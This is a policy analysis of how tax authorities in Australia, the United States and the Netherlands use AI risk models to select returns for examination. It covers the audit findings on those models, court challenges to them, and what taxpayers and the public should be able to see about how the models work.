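Of the models in this audit, those for work-related expenses are the most like an ordinary selection system. People who are not in business claim deductions for items such as tools and travel, and the ATO estimates that incorrect claims cost A$3.6 billion in tax in 2021–22. One model scores the risk that a person's claims are wrong, both overall and for each claim. In tests on data from 2015 to 2020, it raised the share of selected cases with errors by 19 percentage points over an older model.

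In July 2024 the ATO reported strike rates of 97.86 and 99.60 percent for two of these models. A strike rate is the share of closed cases in which an official adjusted at least one claim, so almost none of the reviews appear to have been needless.

This high strike rate needs some caution, because it counts a $20 adjustment the same as a $5,000 one. Officials may also disallow a claim for a real expense because the taxpayer lost the receipts or never replied. Suppose officials close 1,000 cases and adjust 979, 300 of them because of missing paperwork. If half of those 300 people had really spent the money, only 829 of the 1,000 had claimed something they hadn't spent. The ATO would still be right to refuse claims that lacked the required evidence, but the strike rate would be a poor measure of dishonesty. It also can't show how many wrong claims the model missed, and the ATO's regular reports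 did not compare it with the rate before the ATO began using the models.

The ATO checked its main expenses model for two possible biases. It looked at whether the model selected people who prepare their own returns more often than those who use a tax agent, but reached no explicit conclusion. It also found that men were over-represented, and attributed this to the larger deductions they claim. That explanation is plausible, but to rule out bias the ATO would also have to compare how often the model selects men and women whose claims are correct.

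A related tool reads the documents taxpayers send in and points officials to the relevant ones, much as the planned IRS agent would. It was still a pilot in July 2024. A draft evaluation from 2022 found that the tool had not significantly reduced processing times.

The ATO accepted all seven of ANAO's recommendations, which included completing the ethics assessments and specifying requirements for reproducing a model's results. It welcomed the report on the day it came out (ATO, 2025). In May 2024 it had already told staff to introduce peer review, regular performance monitoring and six-monthly reviews of models. It expected to have an AI policy by December 2025 and a common approach to monitoring by December 2026, but did not expect its two main data risks to fall to an acceptable level until 2029. ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a possible further audit,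 which ANAO has not committed to carrying out.

### Repeated reviews of the IRS

American auditors have examined the IRS's use of AI at least five times since mid-2024. In June 2024 GAO reported on models that help choose returns for the National Research Program, which supplies the data behind the DIF score. According to MeriTalk, the IRS had not finished documenting which model options it had considered, how it set risk levels, or what someone would need to run the models. GAO made six recommendations, including four to provide missing documentation and one to plan an evaluation of the redesigned sample. The IRS agreed to all six.

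These gaps are serious because, if models influence the draw and nobody can reconstruct how, an auditor can't check the weights behind an estimate of missed fraud. Any error would then pass into the estimates the IRS uses to judge its other systems.

In November 2024, TIGTA published *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*, an evaluation of AI governance at the IRS. TIGTA could not establish which AI projects the IRS had. The IRS's first list, from July 2023, had 33 projects, but TIGTA concluded that 16 of them were not AI. A second list, from February 2024, had 68. TIGTA attributed the confusion partly to changing federal guidance. It recommended that the IRS speed up work on its new governance structure and restrict employees' access to outside generative AI sites, and the IRS agreed to both.

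Four months later the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI projects, again because federal guidance had changed. It had also stopped checking the quality of entries in its AI inventory because the governance team was losing staff. GAO reported that the team lost more than three-quarters of its people. In February 2026 the IRS brought back an expert review for high-impact uses. An auditor who had closed the recommendation when the IRS agreed to it would have missed these later changes.

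The third review, TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), came closer to measuring how well selection works. It covered the DIF score, the anomaly model and the pilot model from the first section. TIGTA wanted the IRS to feed the results of finished examinations back into its models. The review made three recommendations, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

Feeding results back to the model is sensible, because otherwise it will repeat its mistakes. But because of selective labels, the IRS would also need to add random examinations, or the feedback could reinforce the model's existing selection patterns.

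IRS officials told GAO that a smaller enforcement staff would conduct fewer examinations, leaving too little data to train new models or retrain old ones after a change in tax law. They expected this to make it harder for the agency to avoid examinations that lead to no change in the tax owed, so staff cuts could increase the share of honest taxpayers among those it examines.

### The inventory and the people who left

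GAO's March 2026 report compared the IRS's AI inventory with federal law, guidance from the White House budget office, the IRS's own policy and GAO's accountability framework. Of the 126 entries in June 2025, 62 had at least one fault. Nearly a tenth omitted whether the use was active or what stage it had reached, and at least a tenth omitted a business unit that was involved.

One entry covered three uses of the same IRS tool. The IRS built the tool to help select returns for research, and two other units later began using it to select returns for enforcement. Research selection aims to represent the whole population, whereas enforcement selection aims to find errors, so a design that suits one may be wrong for the other. GAO argued that separate entries would make the agency consider the risks of each use. The IRS disagreed, saying the three uses had a similar goal.

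The inventory also left out several tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. Officials in the Criminal Investigation unit explained that they had found the 2024 rules on commercial software unclear and worried about revealing investigative methods to outsiders. GAO replied that they could describe such tools in general terms and keep a more detailed list inside the unit. The officials planned to add seven uses to the inventory. More may be missing, because about 80 percent of the listed uses involved some contracting and the IRS had not searched thousands of existing contract documents for AI.

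Between January and May 2025, 63 people left the research and statistics unit, about a tenth of its staff. Most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. They retired, resigned, went on long-term leave or lost their jobs because they were still on probation. The IRS later rehired some of the probationary staff but moved many of them to other work. A separate technology team supported 11 AI uses in January 2025. After losing half its staff, it paused or suspended support for ten of them. The procurement office, which would have to find the missing contracts, lost more than 40 percent of its staff between May and June.

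GAO found that the IRS had not identified the AI skills it needed and had no plan to replace those it had lost. A hiring freeze made replacing them difficult, and officials said they would have to rely on training their remaining staff.

The unit that stops fraudulent refunds had also lost 18 percent of its staff by May 2025. TIGTA estimated that this could let through nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds in the next filing season, according to Accounting Today's *IRS faces major management challenges in FY 2026*. This is one of the few staffing findings with a dollar estimate, though the estimate covers only lost revenue and leaves out delays to honest taxpayers' refunds.

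The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. Six months later, TIGTA's cybersecurity review for fiscal 2026 still listed GAO's finding about omitted AI uses as open, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026*.

### Five high-impact systems without a current assessment

TIGTA's latest report on AI, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* (2026-208-059), came out on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In it, TIGTA reviewed five high-impact AI uses, found their data records lacking, and checked their impact assessments against M-25-21.

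Two of the five had no documented impact assessment. ExecutiveGov reports that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance that predated the memorandum. The deadline for complying with the memorandum or obtaining a waiver had passed in April. The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The next auditor should check whether the Treasury's chief AI officer signed waivers covering those seven months.

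Four of the five uses had no records of data-quality testing. The fifth had detailed records of oversight, validation and the management of changes, so there was little excuse for the missing records in the other four. According to FedScoop, managers in the research unit accepted that written procedures lead to more consistent decisions, but had not made such procedures a priority. They also said that, in July 2026, the Treasury had still not sent them guidance on carrying out the memorandum.

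Five systems are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency. Even if TIGTA had drawn them at random, four failures out of five would be consistent with a true rate from about 28 to 99 percent. The finding still matters to the people these five systems select.

The IRS agreed to both recommendations. It said it had put standard procedures for evaluating data quality in place on 13 July, before the report came out. It does not appear to have announced whether it finished the impact assessments by November.

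### Why auditors check records more often than models

None of these audits appears to have rerun a tax model on stored returns or measured how many honest taxpayers the model wrongly selected. The Dutch audit of 2019 and TIGTA's report of May 2025 came closest, because they considered the results of examinations.

Auditors give a lack of skills as one reason. Caralee McLiesh, Australia's Auditor-General, wrote in the foreword to the ATO report that her office would concentrate on governance while it learned to do more technical audits. Testing how AI tools behave in practice would require investment in knowledge, methods and staff. This is a reasonable order of work for an office auditing AI for the first time, but it means that the ATO's "partly effective" rating applies to its management, and the models themselves could be better or worse.

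Cost probably matters just as much. ANAO spent A$892,944 on the audit, which would pay for about 8,900 hours of staff time at A$100 an hour. Examining 5,000 unflagged returns to estimate missed fraud, as in the earlier example, would take 50,000 hours. Rerunning a single model would cost far less, but it requires the original data. The ATO keeps old versions of its code, but not necessarily the data used with them. Officials told ANAO that they had to weigh being able to reproduce results against keeping data they no longer needed.

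A lack of agreed criteria also pushes auditors towards checking procedures rather than a model's results. In TIGTA's cybersecurity review of the same agency in the same year, auditors had a clear criterion, because federal rules set a 30-day limit for repairing critical vulnerabilities. TIGTA could therefore check the systems themselves, and it found that six of the seven it sampled had missed the limit. No rule sets a maximum share of honest taxpayers that a selection model may flag. An auditor who found that a model wrongly flags 5 percent of them would have to argue that this is too many, but could report a missing impact assessment as a plain breach.

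The IRS's chief information officer disputed some of TIGTA's cybersecurity ratings, but the measures were precise enough that the two sides could argue about particular systems and dates.

### Is a missing document a real fault?

A tax authority can object that such findings concern paperwork. IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked their data and found them suitable, and they may well have been right. A bad model can also have good records. All 14 Australian models had been approved, and an authority could fully document a decision to pursue the wrong kind of error.

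An authority can also respond to an audit by merely producing documents. The ATO put its first expenses models into use in August 2021 but completed their data ethics assessment in December 2024, too late to influence the original design. Staff had neglected the assessment, and the data science team had not answered two requests for an update from the ethics team. An auditor who sees a late assessment should ask what the authority changed because of it. If nothing changed, the design may have been sound, or the assessment may have been cursory.

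The authorities' replies are also a poor guide. The IRS and the ATO accepted all 25 recommendations in the five reports whose replies are described here (GAO's two, TIGTA's of 2024 and 2026, and ANAO's). Agreeing takes little effort at the time, and the suspension of central reviews in 2025 shows how quickly the position can change.

Some missing documents are arguably faults in the system itself. In June 2024, GAO warned the IRS that complete documentation would help it retain staff knowledge of the research models. Within a year, 63 people who worked on AI had left the unit responsible for those models. If only a former employee knew the reason for a setting, the remaining staff can run the model but can't tell whether a change in the law has made that setting wrong.

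The Australian expenses models had a similar weakness. The ATO had not recorded why it weighted certain criteria as it did in two of the models, or which versions of outside software it used to develop one of them. ANAO concluded that the ATO might be able to reproduce a result but still be limited in explaining the reasons for it. If a taxpayer asked why the software picked their claim, the ATO could accurately describe the calculation but not justify it.

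Auditors could make their findings more useful by ranking missing records according to which checks they prevent. An inventory entry that omits the expected benefits is a minor gap because someone can quickly fill it in. An unexplained weight is more serious, but developers can test whether it still works even if they can't recover the original reason for it. Missing inputs from the day of scoring are worse still, because nobody can recreate them later.

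American auditors could also go beyond reviewing records without paying for thousands of new examinations. The IRS already examines returns for research, and TIGTA could run the five high-impact systems on a few years of those returns. For systems meant to find the kinds of error that the research examinations measure, TIGTA could then estimate how many incorrect returns each system catches and how many correct ones it flags. To weight the results properly, TIGTA would need to know how the IRS chose the research returns, and GAO found in 2024 that the documentation of that selection was incomplete.

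## What must taxpayers, courts and the public be able to see?

State auditors could count the missing documents at the Australian and American tax authorities because the law lets them demand records. The taxpayers those systems select rarely have that right. A Dutch shopkeeper can read in a public report how often the VAT refund model selects returns with errors, but can't find out why the model picked their shop. Tax authorities argue that openness would help evaders, which is a good reason to hide some facts about a system but not all of them.

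### What secrecy protects

Suppose a tax authority flags electricians who deduct more than $15,000 in vehicle costs. A dishonest electrician with real costs of $6,000 plans to claim $21,000, which would save $3,750 at a tax rate of 25 percent. If the threshold is secret and the system catches 80 percent of such claims, the authority loses $750 on average. If the threshold is public, the electrician claims $14,900 to avoid being flagged, and the authority loses $2,225, nearly three times as much.

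An adviser with 500 clients can estimate a secret threshold by comparing which claims prompted a letter from the tax authority and which did not, while someone who files one return a year learns almost nothing. Secrecy therefore works least well against organised fraud. The authority can respond by changing its thresholds from time to time, which is still better than publishing them.

Knowing the data sources helps an evader much less, and may discourage evasion. The IRS estimates that Americans misreport about 1 percent of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports. People seem to be most honest when they know the tax authority has another record of their income. An electrician who learns that building firms report their payments is less likely to leave out the $15,000. A full list of sources also reveals the gaps, such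 as cash jobs, but tradespeople already know about those.

Whether to publish error rates is a slightly harder question. An evader gains little from knowing that 86 percent of the invented authority's flags are false, or that the system misses a fifth of all fraud. A breakdown by type of fraud would be more useful, because it would show which scheme to try. The authority can publish the overall figures and give the breakdown to its auditors.

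TIGTA's report on the IRS identity-theft filters shows that this separation is practical. It withholds the feature behind the 2024 change but publishes the results, so readers can judge the trade-off without learning how to avoid the filter.

| Information | What an evader gains | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | Almost nothing | Everyone |
| Kinds of data used | Little | Everyone |
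| Overall rates of false flags and missed fraud | Little | Everyone |
| Audit findings | Depends on the detail | Everyone, with a restricted annex |
| Rules, features and weights | A lot | Auditors, and courts if a case turns on them |
| Exact threshold | The most | Auditors, and courts if a case turns on it |
| Reason for one taxpayer's flag | Something about that return | The taxpayer, once disclosure can't spoil the examination |

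The timing of disclosure matters in the last row. A fraudster who learns of the suspicion on the first day might destroy invoices. That danger has mostly passed once the authority has the bank statements and the building firm's record, and an honest taxpayer needs to know the reason for the suspicion to answer it.

### A Dutch company challenges its selection

A small Dutch company that kept books and filed taxes for others asked for a VAT refund for the last quarter of 2022. The tax authority's risk model for refund claims, OB Negatief ("VAT negative"), selected the return. The authority then examined the company's books for 2018 to 2022 and issued bills of more than €64,000, plus penalties of 25 percent for several of those years. VATupdate's *Court upholds VAT assessments and lawfulness of risk selection model* (2026) reports that the District Court of The Hague rejected the company's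 appeal.

The company made three arguments about the model, according to *Rechtbank* (2026), an article in the Dutch accounting publication Accountancy Vanmorgen. It claimed that the selection was a fully automated decision, contrary to the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment; that the model was not in the government's public algorithm register at the time; and that the authority had disclosed too little about its criteria.

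The inspector answered that the model only makes a first selection. An employee then judges whether further examination is needed, and here the employee had seen signs that justified looking at other years. The authority receives about 2.6 million negative VAT returns a year and can't check them all by hand. The model uses tax, payment and company data and the results of earlier manual checks, but no special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity. Staff receive training against bias, and an authorised employee decides on any correction.

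The court saw no reason to doubt any of this. It found that the company had offered only generalities and assumptions, with no concrete facts pointing to discrimination or another improper criterion. It also found no legal basis for the company's request for signals, criteria or internal documents. The court considered the authority's lawful use of the model decisive, and thought the company did not need more information to assess it.

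The outcome on the bill is easy to defend. The company had deducted VAT on private spending, which a firm that does other people's taxes has little excuse for doing. It could not identify any mistake in the figures, even after seeing the bookkeeping files. Cancelling the bill because of a doubtful flag would have let the company keep money it owed.

The reasoning about the model is much weaker because it is circular. In December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that courts can set aside a tax correction if the selection behind it violated a fundamental right, for instance through discrimination. A taxpayer who wants to rely on that needs facts about how the model selects. But a company sees only its own selection, and the Hague court would not order further disclosure unless the company already had such facts. The CJEU resolved a similar problem in equal pay law in the 1989 Danfoss case.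 It held that an employer whose pay system is wholly opaque must prove that the system does not discriminate, once the women affected show that they earn less on average than men. That rule does not apply to tax, and a single company could not supply such an average, but a regulator or a statistics office could.

The Ministerie van Financiën, the Dutch finance ministry, has told parliament that the tax authority switched off OB Negatief and two other VAT models on 20 January 2021, as a precaution, because they might not comply with the GDPR. The authority later turned them back on and accepted the remaining risks, although OB Negatief still had no data protection impact assessment. Nothing in Accountancy Vanmorgen's account suggests that the company told the court about this history. It would not have proved discrimination, but it might have given the judges a reason to ask for documents.

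### What the court accepted as human review

The Hague court considered it sufficient that an employee decided before anything with legal effect happened. According to the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration's public description, *Signal model office test OB (OBN)*, the algorithm determines whether a refund can go out automatically or must wait for a manual assessment, in which an employee checks the return against supporting documents. A selected business can therefore be asked for paperwork and have to wait for its money before any person has judged whether the flag made sense. The Slovak Constitutional Court would require human review first if either of these counts as a measure that harms the business.

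About two-thirds of the selected returns in the 2019 audit of the VAT refund model had no errors, so officials were clearly not issuing a bill for every flagged return. This supports the inspector, but the businesses with error-free returns had already gone through the check.

The Dutch privacy regulator asks for more than an official who is present and has the power to decide. In its October 2024 advice, it took the view that the official who reviews a selection must also know how the selection works (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The reasons that Accountancy Vanmorgen quotes concern whether an employee decided, not what that employee knew.

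In November 2026 the regulator reported that the tax authority fell short on 10 of the 12 points it had checked. Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) lists several of these shortcomings. The authority could not demonstrate meaningful human involvement in decisions that use algorithms, did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria, and lacked adequate logs of who looks at which data. The authority expects to need several more years to fix everything.

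The regulator's findings don't directly contradict the court's, because the regulator was assessing the whole organisation and its findings may not apply to OB Negatief. They differ mostly because the regulator required the authority to show that human review was meaningful, which it couldn't do, while the court required the company to show that it wasn't. Without logs of what an employee opened, neither side can prove much about a review from three years earlier.

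The same court had treated secrecy very differently in 2020, when it ruled on SyRI, a system used mainly against benefits fraud. According to *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met het Europees Verdrag* (Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak, 2020), the court found that the legislation violated the right to private life because it was not transparent enough and did not adequately limit data to a specific purpose or to what was necessary. The state had not disclosed SyRI's risk model, so the judges could not verify how it worked, and they held that against the state. The cases differ in that campaign groups challenged the SyRI law itself, and SyRI could combine files from many public bodies, whereas OB Negatief relies mainly on VAT and company data. Even so, the Hague court has now ruled both ways on which side should bear the consequences when judges cannot check a model.

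### Scores that the law keeps secret

Secrecy is most dangerous where a score can quickly lead to severe measures. Poland's STIR, run by the banks' clearing house since 2018, analyses businesses' bank accounts and gives each business a risk indicator for tax fraud. The head of the National Revenue Administration can then have a firm's accounts frozen for 72 hours, and extend the freeze to three months if there is reason to fear that the firm will leave more than about €10,000 in tax unpaid. The law lists broad types of criteria, such as economic, geographic and behavioural ones and links to other firms, but keeps the algorithm and the indicator secret. Anyone who discloses them without authority risks up to five years in prison.

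There is a good case for freezing an account without warning, because a shell company in a VAT fraud can empty it in minutes. An official orders the freeze and the firm can challenge an extension, but these safeguards help little if the firm can't learn what it has to rebut. Three months without access to its money could put an honest electrical firm out of business if it has wages to pay. The law could let officials withhold their reasons for 72 hours, while the money might still disappear, and require them to disclose the main reason before any extension. Disclosure at that point wouldn't help anyone empty the account, because it would already be frozen.

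France also shields its system from disclosure, but gives taxpayers more protection later. The system, whose name translates roughly as "targeting fraud and enhancing requests", models fraudulent behaviour to help the tax authorities find offences. The lawyer Maximilien Lanna describes it in the same collection as Zußner and Wang, which concerns Mrs Lupin, an invented taxpayer whose tax authority can't explain her bill. French law in principle requires some transparency about public algorithms, but a statutory exception for investigating and preventing offences covers this one, so Mrs Lupin would not get its source code.

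She could still ask, through the tax authority or the data protection authority, to see the information the system holds about her and have mistakes corrected. More importantly, the tax authority must let her see the documents it uses against her, propose any tax correction before making it, and give her a chance to respond. If it wants to impose a penalty, it must always prove its case. France therefore keeps secret how the authority found her, but not the evidence it relies on. The bill could sensibly draw the same line, but this would not help people whom the system repeatedly and wrongly selects, since they never receive a proposed correction.

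### Mrs Lupin's bill in different courts

Almost every contributor to the collection expects Mrs Lupin to get an unexplained bill cancelled. They disagree on what would happen next, which affects how much she or anyone else would learn about the algorithm.

| Legal system | What the court would probably do | Who then settles the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Establish the facts itself and replace the decision | The court |
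| Germany | Investigate, and annul the bill if it is wrong | The court |
| France | Cancel the demand, or reduce the tax | The court |
| Netherlands | Annul for lack of reasons, or let the authority repair them during the case | Usually the authority |
| United Kingdom | Annul for lack of reasons | The authority |
| EU institutions, by analogy | Annul for lack of human involvement or of reasons | The authority |

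A court that annuls the bill and sends the case back to the tax authority puts pressure on the authority to explain its decision. Parona, who writes on EU law, expects that the authority would have to assess the system's output and explain the logic behind it before issuing another penalty. But Mrs Lupin may win her case and still receive the same bill a year later, with better reasons attached.

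A court that decides a case afresh can give a taxpayer a final answer about her tax without examining the model. Zußner writes that in Austria nobody could make the tax authority explain its original decision. German courts would reject a claim from a taxpayer who sought only an explanation and did not challenge the bill. A fault that affects 10,000 taxpayers could therefore remain in the model even after courts had decided many such cases correctly.

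The contribution on the United States is the least convincing. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman think a court would be unlikely to reconsider Mrs Lupin's tax from scratch, and rely on an appeal within the IRS to a person who would have to explain the decision or drop it. But in an ordinary dispute over additional tax, the US Tax Court does decide the amount from scratch. Since Greenberg's Express (1974), it has also generally refused to examine how the IRS arrived at its notice. In the United States, Mrs Lupin would therefore get a new decision but see almost nothing of how she was selected.

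The same contributors mention a case that comes closer to challenging the method. A county in New York used an algorithm to reassess property values, and the taxes of owners whose homes had lost value did not fall. The owners sued together, and the court allowed nearly all their claims to proceed as a class action, which can show a pattern that a single owner's case can't.

Many countries require taxpayers to file an objection with the tax authority before suing. Verboeket and Van den Brink consider this objection stage in the Netherlands especially useful for automated decisions, because it can reveal an error before the system repeats it in many cases. This only works if someone counts the objections for each model and reports them to the model's owners.

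### Why a flag is not proof

In Germany, an automated flag can only give the tax authority a reason to investigate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that the authority must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and that the rules of criminal evidence exclude algorithmic and statistical assessments. The authority would need invoices, bank records or witnesses, and for the more serious offence it would also have to prove intent.

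The arithmetic supports this rule. At the invented authority, a flagged return has a 14 percent chance of being fraudulent, which is too low to meet even a civil standard of "more likely than not". Even if 95 percent of flags were right, convicting everyone flagged would convict 50 innocent people for every 1,000 flagged. A court judging one person could not tell from the error rate whether that person was among the 50.

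A flag can mislead judges as well as officials. If the inspector mentions that "the system" selected Mrs Lupin as a likely fraudster, the judges may read her bank statements with more suspicion. The tax authority could keep the score out of the court file unless the lawfulness of the selection is in dispute. If it relies on the score, it should have to disclose how often such scores are wrong.

### What an explanation has to contain

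In February 2025, the CJEU described what counts as a usable explanation of an automated decision (Dun & Bradstreet Austria, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

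For the electrician, such an explanation could read, "We selected your return because a building firm reported a $15,000 payment that we could not find in your income. Without that difference, we would not have selected it." The electrician would then know which record to challenge, which makes this explanation far more useful than a score of 87 or a list of 300 variables.

This kind of explanation can conflict with secrecy, a problem that is less obvious in credit scoring. For example, "We would not have selected you if your vehicle costs had been $15,000 or less" reveals the exact threshold. The authority could instead tell the electrician that the vehicle costs were far above those of similar businesses, without giving the threshold. This is less precise, but it still shows the electrician what evidence to send.

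In tax, the limits of Article 22 also apply to this right. An authority can argue that an official made the decision, a company like the one in The Hague has no claim under the GDPR, and legislation can restrict access to protect tax collection. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when disclosure would endanger a business secret, and insisted that the interests be weighed case by case. That is an argument against blanket secrecy in tax, but the French exception protects investigations rather than trade secrets, so a court would have to extend that reasoning to strike it down.

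In a 2022 article, *Towards eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Tax Law*, Błażej Kuźniacki, Marco Almada and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for tax, based on constitutional principles, human rights and data protection law rather than Article 22 alone. Taxpayers should get at least enough explanation to understand how the system contributed to a decision about them and to contest it. The strength of this standard is that it is based on the explanation's purpose. A plain sentence could meet it without any code being published, whereas publishing unreadable code would not. The standard is harder to apply to selection for examination, where there may be no decision to contest. A modest remedy would be to send taxpayers a letter at the end of each examination, giving the reason for selection and whether it proved correct.

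### Public registers

Taxpayers have to know that a system exists before they can ask how it works. In 2023 Tom Elsbury, a British tax adviser, asked HMRC whether its team for research and development tax credits used large language models, and for related details. HMRC first acknowledged that it held relevant information but refused to release it, then would neither confirm nor deny holding any. The Information Commissioner accepted this position, but in 2025 the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information and, if it did, to release it or give proper grounds for refusing. The tribunal found the arguments about harm to tax collection unpersuasive and gave more weight to the damage that secrecy does to taxpayers' trust. It also thought it was rather late for HMRC to take this position after acknowledging that it held the information.

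A public register should make such lawsuits unnecessary. The Dutch register has a fairly detailed entry on OB Negatief. According to the entry, the model has two parts. A statistical model, trained on past data, scores each refund claim from a small or medium-sized business by combining the chance of an error with the likely size of the correction. Fixed rules written by experts can also send a claim for manual assessment. The model does not update itself, and staff retrain it when necessary.

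This would have let the company in The Hague ask whether it was selected because of its score or a fixed rule. A rule can contain an error that a tax lawyer would spot, while a score trained partly on earlier manual assessments may repeat the habits of the officials who made them.

The entry for OB Negatief also claims that the algorithm finds more incorrect returns than manual selection and picks fewer correct ones, but gives no figures. It reasonably omits the threshold, but it should include an error rate. The field for an impact assessment is empty, as it is in 40 of the 41 most recently changed entries on the register's page for the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration. The exception is a program that reads notarial deeds. Readers can't tell from an empty field whether anyone carried out an assessment, though a register is meant to show them.

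The same page does include an algorithm that selects 3,600 small and medium-sized businesses at random for an examination of their books. Anyone can therefore see that the authority has a way to measure errors its risk models miss. The authority could publish the results next to the models.

Britain's register covers the whole of central government and some other public bodies. In March 2026 it had 125 records, of which 11 mentioned fraud. The Dutch tax authority alone has more than 40 entries, though comparing the counts somewhat overstates its openness. Five of its entries concern refunds and advance payments of health insurance contributions, which another country might have put in one record. A single full record of a fraud model, including its error rates, would be more useful than any number of short ones.

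Registers also leave out some systems. The Dutch authority sensibly chooses to omit algorithms that only carry out a calculation laid down in law, but other gaps are harder to excuse. In an example from benefits, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch benefits office still uses an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The office wants to offer them help, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2025 that staff who look for abuse could read notes made by the staff offering help, a risk that parents could not have discovered from the register.

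The digital rights group Bits of Freedom gave the Dutch tax authority its Big Brother Award in early 2026. The jury claimed that half of about a hundred algorithms broke the rules, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Belastingdienst krijgt Big Brother Award om onrechtmatig algoritmegebruik* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the authority can't check billions of euros in tax without algorithms and was already reviewing them. Both statements can be true, but the public can't use the algorithm register to verify the jury's claim, because it doesn't show which entries have passed a legal check. Adding a column with the date and result of each entry's last technical audit would make that possible.

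A register describes systems, but people may also want to know what an authority has recorded about them. Two Dutch citizens asked whether they were on the tax authority's "blacklists". On 30 September 2026 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the finance minister had not answered properly and must decide again, because he had not searched a digital "data vault" and other restricted areas (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek*, 2026). A right of access is of little use if the authority chooses where to look, so its map of data sources should include archives and closed systems.

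### Letting someone else look

A tax authority can show secret material to someone who will keep it confidential. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU required the company to give allegedly protected information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. A tax court could likewise decide how much of a risk model a taxpayer may see. Dutch procedure already allows a party to ask that only the judges see a document. Judges who are not hearing the case usually decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, the court may use the document only with the other side's consent. The Hague court could have used this procedure to check the inspector's description of OB Negatief, had it thought a check necessary.

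Private inspection has an obvious weakness. The electrician can't point out that a secret document is wrong. Judges may also not notice a statistical fault, since they usually know less about models than the people who built them. An independent expert who sees the material can help with both problems, especially if the taxpayer may put questions to the expert. For most cases, five would do:

- Which part of the system selected this return?
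- Were the data about this taxpayer correct on that day?
- Did any input stand in for a protected trait?
- How often are flags of this kind wrong?
- What did the official see before going ahead?

The expert can answer nearly all of this in public without giving away a rule or a threshold.

Repeating a full expert examination of the model for every taxpayer would be wasteful. If 200 people challenged the same model and an expert spent 40 hours on each case, the work would take 8,000 hours. A technical audit of the model might take 1,000 hours, and every court could then rely on it, leaving perhaps five hours of work per case to check the individual data. The audit has to cover the version of the model in use on the day the taxpayer was selected. Someone other than the tax authority also has to choose the auditor, or taxpayers will have little reason to trust the audit.

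In 2025 the Dutch privacy regulator asked the tax authority for the purpose, indicators, legal checks and risks of all its selection tools. The public saw the regulator's conclusion but not the indicators. The reported result, failure on 10 of 12 points, covers the authority as a whole, so a business waiting for its VAT refund can't tell whether OB Negatief was one of the models that fell short. The regulator could go further by publishing a pass or fail for each registered model, with the date and version, without giving tax evaders any new information.
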